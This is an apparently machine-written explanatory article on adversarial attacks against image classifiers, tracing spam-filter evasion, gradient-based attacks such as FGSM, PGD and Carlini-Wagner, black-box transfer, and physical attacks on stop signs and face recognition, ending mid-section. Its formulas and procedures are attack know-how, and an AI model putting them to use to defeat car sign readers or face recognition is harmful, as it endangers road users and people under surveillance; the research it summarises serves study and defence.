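# Adversarial attacks on computer vision before chatbots, from altered road signs to language models

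## How a car reads a road sign and what an attacker can change

Adversarial attacks on computer vision are deliberate changes to an image, or to an object in front of a camera, that make a recognition system give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017) put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a neural network they had trained on US road signs read it as Speed Limit 45.

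From about 2013 to 2022, most security research on AI systems dealt with image recognition, and road signs were a frequent target. Some attacks use stickers on a sign to fool the network that recognises it, but that network does only one of the jobs between the car's camera and its brakes.

### From the camera to the brakes

As a car approaches a stop sign, its camera records a stream of frames. Each frame is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is a few numbers between 0 and 255 that give its colour. Nothing in the frame marks which pixels belong to the sign.

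The car finds the sign with a detector, a neural network that takes in a whole frame and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues divide the common detectors into one-stage designs such as YOLO, which are usually faster, and two-stage designs such as Faster R-CNN, which are usually more accurate.

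A detector can sometimes name the sign by itself. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that YOLO trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs, has a label for stop signs but for no other road sign. To tell dozens of signs apart, the textbook arrangement adds a second network, a classifier. Software crops the detected sign from the frame, resizes it and passes it to the classifier, which scores every kind of sign in its training data. The kind with the highest score becomes the reading. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a classifier of this sort and cropped the images by hand, so their main experiment did not use a detector.

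Detectors can miss a sign in a single frame even when nobody has altered it. Wang and colleagues filmed an ordinary stop sign from the driving lane and ran the video through several detectors. The older YOLO v2 found the sign in 71.3% of frames at 10 to 15 metres, in 31.3% at 15 to 20 metres and in none beyond that. YOLO v3 found it in every frame up to 20 metres. Because of these misses, a car has a tracker, which matches detections of the same object across successive frames and keeps the object on its output list even if the detector misses it in a few of them. Eykholt and colleagues expected a simpler method, a majority vote over every tenth frame or so. Some production cars go further and remember a sign until they have driven past it.

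The planner uses the tracked objects and the car's own position and speed to produce a path and a speed to follow, in this case ending at the stop line. A controller turns that into commands for throttle, brake and steering. Wang and colleagues put the braking distance at 30 miles per hour at around 15 metres. At that speed the car covers about 13 metres a second, so a detector that first finds the sign at 25 metres leaves roughly three quarters of a second before the car has to brake. An attacker who wants the car to run the sign needs the detector's readings to fail at that distance, because fooling it at five metres is of little use if the car is already stopping.

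Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can confirm that a pedestrian or a truck is there, but it cannot make up for a misread sign. Pavlitska and colleagues note that sign recognition depends on camera images alone.

### Displaying a limit and obeying it

Not every car has the whole chain. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) uses the scale of the engineering body SAE, which grades vehicles from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). In a car with driver assistance, the chain may end when the car recognises the sign and shows a "25" on the dashboard, leaving the driver to decide what to do. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found camera-based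 sign recognition in at least 13 of them. If an attack on this kind of display succeeds, the icon is wrong or missing, but the driver can also see the sign.

Automated driving systems can act on the signs they recognise. Wang, Xie and their co-authors give Tesla as an example of a system that tries to do this by itself, and they worry about missed stops, speeding and sudden emergency braking. A claim that an attack fooled a car can therefore mean anything from the car displaying the wrong icon to it driving into the middle of a junction.

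### The vocabulary of attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe adversarial examples as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that a model gets wrong with high confidence. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call it a misconception that the change must be as small as possible. Tiny changes are useful for studying how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker has no reason to stop at the minimum and would rather make the model confidently wrong. Stickers on a stop sign are plainly visible, but people ignore them because they look like graffiti. In the wider sense, an *adversarial example* is any input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong output, and the *perturbation* is the change itself, such as shifted pixel values or stickers.

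If *f* is the model, *x* a picture of a stop sign, *y* the correct label "stop" and *δ* the perturbation, then the adversarial example is *x* + *δ*. In an *untargeted* attack, the attacker only needs *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, so any wrong label will do, such as "yield" or "no entry". In a *targeted* attack, the attacker picks a wrong label *y*\*, say Speed Limit 45, and needs *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y*\*. Targeted attacks are harder because only one wrong label counts. The distinction matters less for road safety, because failing to read "stop" is dangerous whatever label the car reads instead.

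The attacker's knowledge matters at least as much. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's internals, for example after downloading a published sign classifier with its weights. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker lacks them, as with the closed software in a car from a dealership. Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker knows something about the system. Anyone who attacks a sign reader knows that it takes pixels as input and that its makers trained it on pictures of signs.

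Researchers disagree about which setting fits cars. Eykholt and colleagues worked white-box, partly because a defender should know what the strongest attacker can do, and partly because they thought an attacker could reverse-engineer a vehicle and closely copy its model. Seven years later, Wang, Xie and their co-authors wrote that there was no effective general way to do this for commercial sign readers. If they are right, white-box success rates are best treated as an upper limit on what a roadside attacker could achieve.

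An attacker who can't inspect the car's model can train or download a *surrogate model*, such as an open-source sign detector, use it to compute the stickers, and then try them on the real car. An attack computed on one model *transfers* if it also works on another. Transfer can fail completely, and the attacker finds out whether the stickers work on a given car by trying them.

A detector can make two kinds of error that a classifier alone cannot, because a classifier is given a sign that has already been located and has to choose a label for it. A *hiding attack* makes the detector miss a real sign. For example, a printed patch on a stop sign can keep the detector from drawing a box around it. An *appearing attack* makes the detector report a sign that isn't there, for example by getting it to mistake a roadside poster for a speed limit sign.

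An attack's *model-level* success is the share of single frames in which the model's output is wrong. Its *system-level* success is the share of attempts in which the whole car does or displays the wrong thing, such as driving over the stop line. An attack can easily have a high model-level success rate and a low system-level one. Suppose a patch hides a stop sign in 90% of frames, the car gets 20 frames before it has to brake, and one good frame is enough for it to stop. If the frames were independent, the patch would hide the sign in all 20 only about 12% of the time. That figure is only an illustration, because neighbouring frames look nearly alike and so are not independent, and real trackers may need more than one good frame.

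### Spam filters came first

Spam filters faced adversarial attacks before image classifiers did. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Spammers had learned to add innocent words to their messages and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation. In the game, the spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message through, and gives up if the changes cost more than the message is worth. The changes also can't garble the message so much that it no longer sells anything. An attacker altering a stop sign has a similar constraint, since people must still see an ordinary, slightly vandalised stop sign.

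Lowd and Meek soon measured how well the trick worked in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. The two filters they studied give each word a weight, add up the weights and block the message if the total is too high, so words typical of honest mail lower the total. An attacker without access to the filter could find such words by comparing public texts, such as news articles, with a public archive of spam. Adding 150 or fewer words from the best of these lists got half of the blocked spam past either filter. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 30 words. Adding random dictionary words backfired, apparently because so much spam already contained them.

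In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek criticised earlier work for assuming that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, and gave methods for learning enough about an unknown filter to attack it. This difference in what the attacker knows is an early form of the distinction between white-box and black-box attacks.

It is easy to see which words to change to fool a linear filter, which adds up weights. For a while researchers hoped that nonlinear models would hold up better. Biggio and Roli describe a detector for malicious PDF files that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built in 2013. The most aggressive evasion the pair could think of worked on only 0.025% of the files. They wrongly credited the model's nonlinearity, when in fact their attack suited linear models and was too simple for this one.

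In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that dates from a 2013 conference, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used the gradient of the model's score, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input moves the score fastest. Their attack follows that direction step by step until the model classifies a malicious file as legitimate, and it caps the total change. It works on neural networks as well as on simpler models, and they tried it on PDF files and images of handwritten digits. They also considered an attacker who has no access to the model and trains a surrogate on similar data, which Biggio and Roli count as the first evidence that attacks transfer from one model to another.

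Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were trying to understand what deep networks learn. According to Biggio and Roli, they looked for the smallest change to an image that would flip its label, and expected to see the background or the object's shape change. Instead, the picture looked the same. The same perturbation could also fool a second network that they had trained on different images. The paper caught the attention of the wider field, and many later papers dated the whole subject from it. Biggio and Roli object to that dating, and although they have a stake in who was first, the earlier spam papers support them.

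### Why vision became the test bed

Researchers took up attacks on road signs partly because of timing. Image recognition was the first great success of deep learning, and reading road signs was part of that success. Pavlitska and colleagues credit Sermanet and a co-author with the first network to beat human scores on a standard set of German signs. Researchers then had an obvious reason to study how a model that outscored people could fail on a picture any child can read.

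Images are also convenient to attack because a pixel's value can change by one or two steps out of 255 without anyone noticing. A spammer has to add or remove a whole word, and a malicious PDF may stop working if its author removes anything. Gradient methods rely on small changes like those to pixels, and they have trouble when the input can only change in jumps.

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), from 2011, holds more than 50,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, some only 15 pixels across, and can be used only for classification. Its US counterpart, LISA, also from 2011, has about 6,000 annotated images of 47 kinds of sign. It includes whole road scenes, so it can be used for detection too. Both are imperfect stand-ins for what a car sees. LISA has so few examples of some signs that Eykholt and colleagues kept only the 17 most common. For their GTSRB model, they replaced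 the German stop signs with American ones because they had no German stop sign to test on. Their classifiers, LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, correctly identified 91% and 95.7% of unaltered test images, respectively.

Both models are small (LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer), and according to Pavlitska and colleagues, both became standard targets for later attacks. Of the 19 attack papers in their overview, 13 used GTSRB. This made results easier to compare, but it also meant that much of the evidence about road signs came from cropped pictures in one German collection.

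Eykholt and colleagues chose road signs because they matter for safety, and because an attacker with no access to a car's software can still walk up to a sign. Signs are also cheap to print and easy to carry outdoors, so researchers could test their attacks on real objects. Wang, Xie and their co-authors list six papers from 2017 to 2024 that used physical patches or posters to make vision systems miss real signs or detect false ones. Only two of the six included tests on a commercial vehicle, and each of those tried a single vehicle model.

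## How perturbations were computed on image files

The earliest attacks on image-recognition networks took place entirely inside a computer. The attacker had the image file and all the network's weights, computed new pixel values, and fed the altered file directly to the network. With no camera in between, these are about the easiest conditions an attacker can have.

All of these attacks use the network's *loss*, a number that is low when the network's output fits a given label and high when it doesn't. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss on a set of training images, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the image, either to raise the loss for the correct label or to lower it for a wrong one.

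### The search for the closest image

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues wrote the attack as an optimisation problem. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the task is to find the perturbation *δ* that solves:

minimise ‖*δ*‖₂ such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y*\* and every value in *x* + *δ* stays between 0 and 1

Here ‖*δ*‖₂ is ordinary distance: square the change to each pixel value, add up the squares and take the root. In words, the attacker wants the closest valid image that gets the chosen wrong label *y*\*. This is hard to solve directly, because the condition on the label is all or nothing and gives the search no hint that it is getting warmer. So they solved a softer problem, where *L* is the loss:

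minimise *c* · ‖*δ*‖ + *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*\*)

The first term keeps the change small, the second pulls the image towards the wrong label, and the constant *c* sets the balance. They ran a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS with different values of *c* to find the smallest change that still produced the wrong label. The result is only approximately the closest image with that label, because the search can get stuck in one of the many dips in a neural network's loss.

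The attack worked on every image tested. It made AlexNet, a well-known photo classifier from 2012, label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, less than two steps on the 255-step scale of pixel values.

Random noise did far less damage than computed perturbations. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, one of the networks tested got only 1.64% of ordinary test images wrong. Computed perturbations with an average size of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Even when much heavier noise made the digits hardly readable, the classifier still got about half of them right.

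### One step along the gradient

L-BFGS is slow because it has to evaluate the network many times for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) replaced the search with a single formula, the *fast gradient sign method*:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss for the correct label *y* rises as that value increases. The attack uses only the sign of each entry, moving every pixel value by the same small amount *ε* in the direction that raises the loss. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient for the wrong label *y*\* and subtracts instead of adding. Either attack requires one backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses at every step.

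With *ε* = 0.25 on MNIST, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper maxout network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a maxout network got 87.15% wrong at *ε* = 0.1, but this *ε* applies to preprocessed pixel values and isn't comparable with the one used for the digits.

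A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so it is easily visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it because MNIST pixels are basically either ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits. They needed a much smaller change for photographs. In their demonstration on GoogLeNet, a large photo classifier, *ε* matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

### How small changes add up

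They arrived at the formula by thinking about linear models. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, *w* · *x*, a perturbation *δ* shifts the score by *w* · *δ*. When no pixel value may move by more than *ε*, the shift is largest if each one moves by *ε* in the direction of its weight's sign. With *n* pixel values and weights of average size *m*, that shift is *εmn*.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three per pixel. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and every value moves by 8/255, about 3% of the range. Changing one value shifts the score by about 0.0003. Changing all of them, each in its worst direction, shifts it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the signs are random instead, most of the shifts cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017.

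Now suppose that a score above zero means "stop" and that a picture of a stop sign scores 0.5. The worst-case perturbation lowers the score to −0.46. Random noise of the same size would have to shift the score by almost 29 standard deviations to take it below zero, which would essentially never happen. The gap widens with image size, because the worst-case shift grows in proportion to *n* and the typical random shift grows only with the square root of *n* (assuming the typical weight stays the same size).

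This explains why random noise has little effect and why an attack needs only the sign of the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s, and perturbations with *ε* = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

The arithmetic is simplified. A deep network isn't one weighted sum, so a gradient computed at the original image is reliable only near that image. Whether a shift of 0.96 changes the label depends on how far apart the scores were at the start, which the example assumes. The example also takes the weights as given, and doesn't explain why training should spread weight over thousands of pixel values in a pattern that means nothing to a person.

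### Many small steps

Since the gradient changes as the image changes, it helps to take shorter steps and look again after each one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Kurakin and colleagues with this iterative version of the fast gradient sign method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated it as a case of *projected gradient descent* (PGD), a standard way to optimise under a constraint:

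*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

At each step *t*, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image *x*ₜ and moves every pixel value by a small amount *α*. The projection Π then brings any value that differs from the original by more than *ε* back within that limit. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point within the allowed range. On CIFAR-10 they used *ε* = 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, with 7 or 20 steps of size 2.

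The extra steps matter when measuring how well a network withstands attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist them. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. Testing it with the one-step attack alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

PGD can get stuck too, and could in principle miss a much worse perturbation. To check, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" ran the attack on a handful of images, from 100,000 random starting points around each. The runs ended at quite different perturbations with nearly the same loss. From this, the paper conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. It couldn't rule out isolated exceptions, and the conjecture doesn't cover attacks that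 use other information.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the most damage within it. Carlini and Wagner went back to the original question of how small a change can be, and built a better version of the 2013 search. Their main attack solves:

minimise ‖*δ*‖₂² + *c* · *g*(*x* + *δ*), where *g*(*x*′) = max(max over *i* ≠ *y*\* of *Z*ᵢ(*x*′) − *Z*_*y*\*(*x*′), −*κ*)

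*Z*ᵢ is the network's raw score for label *i*, before the last layer converts scores into probabilities. *g* measures how far the score of the wrong label *y*\* is below the highest score among the other labels. With *κ* = 0, further changes to the image no longer lower *g* once the two scores are equal. With a larger *κ*, the search continues until the score of *y*\* is higher by *κ*, so the network makes the mistake with more confidence.

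The switch to raw scores mattered most, because a loss built on probabilities can be nearly flat around the original image and steep near the adversarial one. For one such loss, they measured average gradients of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial image, so no single value of *c* suits the whole search. They also wrote each pixel value as (tanh(*w*) + 1)/2, so that the optimiser could vary *w* freely while the pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. At the end they rounded to whole pixel values, because an image file can't store anything finer. Their perturbations were so small that rounding spoiled some of them.

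They made two more versions, one that changes as few pixels as possible and one that keeps the largest change to any pixel value small. The table compares the second with the gradient sign methods on attacks that target a randomly chosen wrong label. Each cell gives the success rate and, in brackets, the largest change averaged over successful attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
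|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 42% (0.26) | 51% (0.029) | 2% (0.064) |
| Iterative gradient sign | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.014) | 99% (0.01) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% (0.16) | 100% (0.013) | 100% (0.006) |

On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner attacked the Inception v3 network. The one-step method reached a particular wrong label only 2% of the time, even though they allowed every method as large a change as it needed. When any wrong label counted, it succeeded on every picture with an average change of 0.004, about 1/255 of the pixel range.

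Their attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier methods, but it took no more than a few minutes per image. It broke defensive distillation, the defence they had designed it to defeat.

### Why researchers bounded the change

Researchers measured the size of a perturbation with a single number called a *norm*, because nobody has a formula for whether an altered image still looks the same to people. Three norms were common: *L*₀ counts the pixels that changed, *L*₂ is the ordinary distance used in the 2013 attack, and *L*∞ is the largest change to any one pixel value. The fast gradient sign method and Mądry's version of PGD both keep *L*∞ within *ε*.

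Goodfellow and colleagues gave a physical argument for using *L*∞. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. But the argument only covers values of *ε* below 1/255, and 8/255 is eight times that limit.

The convention caught on for more practical reasons, I think it is fair to infer from how these papers use it.

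When *ε* is small, the perturbation can't change the correct label, so nobody has to inspect ten thousand altered images by eye. The bound also lets two laboratories compare accuracy under attack, and enforcing it takes one line of code. By 2016 the three norms were also customary, and Carlini and Wagner used them partly because most earlier work had.

A bound also lets a defender make a claim that others can check. Mądry and colleagues fix the set of allowed perturbations, then look for a network whose loss stays low on all of them. If it does, no attack within the set can succeed. They used the same reasoning to show that an earlier paper's reported 70% accuracy at *ε* = 0.7 was impossible. An attacker who may move each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can tell those images apart.

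Carlini and Wagner conceded that no norm matches human perception perfectly. Stickers on a stop sign change some pixels far more than a small *L*∞ bound allows, yet drivers can still read the sign. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can also exceed the bound, though hardly anyone would notice. Accuracy within a norm bound therefore measures a network's sensitivity to one kind of change, and is a poor guide to how someone could attack it by putting printed images on real signs.

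### Attacking a network without seeing inside it

All of these formulas need the network's gradient, which an outsider doesn't have. An outsider can instead compute perturbations on a different network, because some of them transfer to the target. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained separate networks on each half. Perturbations computed on a network from the first half fooled a network from the second only 5.9% of the time. When they enlarged the perturbations to a size of 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

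Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned this into an attack on a network that they could only query. They uploaded MNIST to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier automatically and returned nothing but labels. Then they built a surrogate model:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind. In one version, these were 100 digits that the researchers drew with a laptop trackpad.
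2. Send them to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the surrogate on those labels.
4. Move each image a small step in the direction in which the surrogate's output for that label changes fastest, add the results to the collection, and go back to step 2.

The fourth step puts the new queries where they reveal most about the boundaries between labels. Querying with random noise didn't work. Six rounds of doubling turned the 100 drawings into 6,400 images. The resulting surrogate classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, but its adversarial examples, made with the fast gradient sign method at *ε* = 0.3, still fooled MetaMind's classifier 78.72% of the time. The rate was 84.24% for a surrogate that started from 150 real MNIST images.

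Papernot and colleagues also attacked a road-sign classifier they had trained themselves on the German GTSRB images. Between 64.24% and 69.03% of the adversarial examples transferred to it, while over 98% fooled the surrogates on which they were computed. The least accurate surrogate did about as well as the others or better, so a surrogate needn't classify signs accurately to be useful to an attacker.

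The researchers also ran the attack on models hosted by Amazon and Google, with error rates of 96.19% and 88.94% respectively. This took labels for only 800 inputs, according to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). The models belonged to the researchers' own accounts, so these figures don't show that the attack broke Google's own image recognition. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was meant for training on a customer's own data, unlike the ready-made Cloud Vision product.

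The perturbations were also large. The MNIST value, *ε* = 0.3, is nearly ten times 8/255. In a test against the researchers' own digit classifier, 85.22% of the examples transferred at *ε* = 0.5 but only 22.35% at *ε* = 0.25.

How well adversarial examples transfer also depends on the target. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their hardened CIFAR-10 network with examples from an ordinarily trained copy, the hardened network's accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 86.0%. Examples from a copy hardened in the same way reduced it to 64.2%. An attacker does best with a surrogate that resembles the target, but may not know enough about a closed system to build one.

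### Why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are like the rational numbers: so rare that they never turn up in a test set, but so densely scattered that there is one next to almost every image. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this doesn't explain transfer, because if the examples sat in tiny pockets, two separately trained networks should have their pockets in different places. They also moved images steadily along the gradient sign direction and found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers.

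"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" attributes these errors to linearity. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, but many small changes to the input can then add up to a large change in the output. If different networks learn roughly the same weights from the same task, this also explains why an example that fools one can fool another. When a maxout network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and a much less linear type of network did so 54.3% of the time. The paper acknowledges that linearity doesn't explain every mistake.

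Carlini and Wagner found independent support for the linear explanation of adversarial examples. As they moved gradually from an original image to its adversarial version, the raw score for the wrong label rose almost in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9.

Other results fit the linear explanation less well. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and larger perturbations matched the gradient less closely. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a maxout network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on such examples. The retrained network had the same number of inputs and the same nearly linear parts, so a network's vulnerability must also depend on what it has learned.

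Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. In their framework, a *feature* is any function *φ* that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry something looks. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

E[*y* · *φ*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*, for some *ρ* > 0

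It is robust if this remains true after an attacker has done their worst within the allowed perturbations:

E[min over *δ* of *y* · *φ*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*, for some *γ* > 0

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" claims that ordinary photographs are full of features that are useful for classification but not robust. People don't notice them, but a network trained only for accuracy will use them, and an attacker can flip them with a small perturbation.

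In one experiment, researchers slightly perturbed each photograph in a training set until a standard network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", which would look wrong to a person. Surprisingly, a new network trained on these images classified ordinary, unaltered photographs well. The perturbations must therefore have carried real information about the new classes, rather than being meaningless quirks of the first network.

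In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from a network that already resisted attacks and built training images that kept mainly the features it used. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable resistance. When they repeated the procedure starting from a standard network, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes that removing the fragile features reduced accuracy on natural images.

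This account explains transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs will learn similar features. Even *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), whose title is a direct reply, grants that it explains well why adversarial examples exist and why they transfer. The features account is also compatible with much of the linear account, which uses the weighted sum to explain how thousands of tiny changes can move a score. Predictive but fragile features explain why training would give weight to the patterns those changes alter.

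Useful but fragile features aren't the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed ones that don't exploit such features. A new network trained on these examples learns nothing that carries over to ordinary images. The difference between what people and machines can see may also be less sharp than the theory suggests. *Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people looking at certain adversarial images agreed with the machine's label well above chance. Neither point undermines Ilyas and colleagues' practical conclusion that attackers will have something to exploit as long as useful, fragile features exist and nothing in training discourages a network from using them.

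## Printed patterns in front of a camera

An attacker at the roadside can change only the physical object, not the digital image the car's network receives. The printer, light, lens and distance all alter the perturbation before it reaches the network. Many perturbations computed on image files were smaller than an ordinary printer's errors, so it wasn't obvious that any would still work after being printed and photographed.

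### Photographs of printouts

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) computed perturbations against the photo classifier Inception v3, printed the original and altered pictures on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a phone. They took the photos in normal indoor light with the phone pointed roughly straight at the page, and they did not adapt the perturbations for the camera. Software used QR codes in the corners of each page to crop and straighten the pictures, which Inception v3 then classified.

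With the one-step fast gradient sign method at *ε* = 16 (on the scale of 0 to 255), the network correctly classified 36.3% of the altered files and 36.4% of the photographs of their printouts, so printing and photographing the images had almost no effect on the attack. The network classified 79.8% of the photographed originals correctly. An iterative attack that aimed for the label the network considered least likely reduced accuracy to 1.0% on the files but only to 60.0% on the photographs.

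Kurakin and colleagues defined the *destruction rate* as the share of successful attacks that fail once the altered picture is printed and photographed. An attack is successful if the network classified the original picture correctly and the altered one incorrectly, and it fails if the network classifies the photograph correctly.

| Attack | *ε* = 16 | *ε* = 8 | *ε* = 4 | *ε* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
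| Fast gradient sign | 12.5% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 61.1% |
| Iterative, any wrong label | 40.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 71.7% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 72.2% | 86.3% | 90.3% | 82.1% |

Their explanation is that iterative attacks find subtler patterns, which photography wipes out. Two other results support it. At *ε* = 16, the destruction rates of the two iterative attacks rose to 60.0% and 87.5% when they kept only pictures that the network got wrong with at least 80% confidence, so selecting for high confidence did not produce sturdier examples. When they altered the files directly, changes in brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and the untargeted iterative examples, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of iterative ones.

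Kurakin and colleagues also viewed printouts through a phone app that ran a different model, and the app misclassified a picture of a washing machine. This was a demonstration, and they reported no success rate for it.

### Eyeglass frames and the printability score

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked face-recognition networks whose internals they knew. They changed only the pixels covered by a pair of glasses, but by any amount, whereas Kurakin and colleagues changed every pixel a little.

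They started with image files. Perturbing the whole face always worked, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel. But when they printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, so a printer would have buried the attack. They therefore restricted the perturbation to the frames, about 6% of the picture, and solved this problem:

minimise Σ *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*\*) + *κ*₁ · TV(*δ*) + *κ*₂ · NPS(*δ*), summed over all photos *x* in a set *X*

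The first term is the loss for the person the attacker wants to impersonate, summed over a few dozen photos of the attacker so that the frames don't depend on one pose. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low makes the pattern smooth, which is necessary because a camera won't accurately capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels.

NPS is the *non-printability score*, a penalty for colours that the printer can't reproduce. Sharif and colleagues printed a palette covering a fifth of the possible colours, photographed it, and reduced the 10,000 or more colours in the photo to a representative set *P* of 30. The score of a pixel with colour *q* is the product of its distances to all of them:

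NPS(*q*) = ∏ |*q* − *p*|, over all *p* in *P*

If *q* matches any printable colour, one factor is zero and so is the product. Suppose a printer could produce only three greys, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A pixel at 0.5 would score 0, one at 0.55 would score about 0.004, and pure white at 1.0 would score 0.08. Minimising the sum of these scores over the frames favours colours that the printer can produce. Even those colours shift when printed, so Sharif and colleagues measured the shifts and requested whichever colour would print closest to the one they wanted.

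The researchers printed the frames on glossy paper for about $0.22 a pair, cut them out and stuck them to real glasses. Three of the researchers wore the glasses to test them against two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Each stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved slightly between photos.

In six tests, the frames succeeded if the network identified the wearer as anyone else. They worked in 97% to 100% of photos in five of the tests and in none in the sixth. The wearer in the sixth test was the only person in that network's training set who wore glasses, which may have made glasses a clue to his identity. With larger frames, covering 10% of the picture, he avoided recognition in 80% of photos.

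Impersonation results varied more. One man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of photos and for John Malkovich in all of them, but attempts to impersonate Clive Owen and Colin Powell worked only about 16% of the time. When the system accepted only matches above a confidence threshold, the Jovovich rate fell to 48.48% and the Owen and Powell rates fell to zero.

Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that the attack would be harder on a street, where the attacker can't control light or distance. The glasses still started a line of research. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to keep faces from being recognised, describes how that research moved on to stickers and face masks, and then to patterns computed on 3D models of the face.

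### "No need to worry"

Both experiments kept the camera close and fairly still, whereas a car drives towards a sign. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this difference makes the attacks mostly harmless to self-driving cars. The sign covers more pixels as the car approaches, and a perturbation computed for one size may not work at another. The car would then misread the sign only within a narrow range of distances, and a majority vote over successive frames would correct the error.

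To test this, they photographed stop signs from a car window and cropped 100 of them. They attacked the YOLO detector with the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it and the older L-BFGS search. A detector has no single label to attack, so they pushed all its output values towards zero, which means no object is detected. They allowed large pixel changes, up to 51 out of 255 for the fast method, so that a failure couldn't be blamed on a weak attack. Then they printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances represented a real sign a few metres away.

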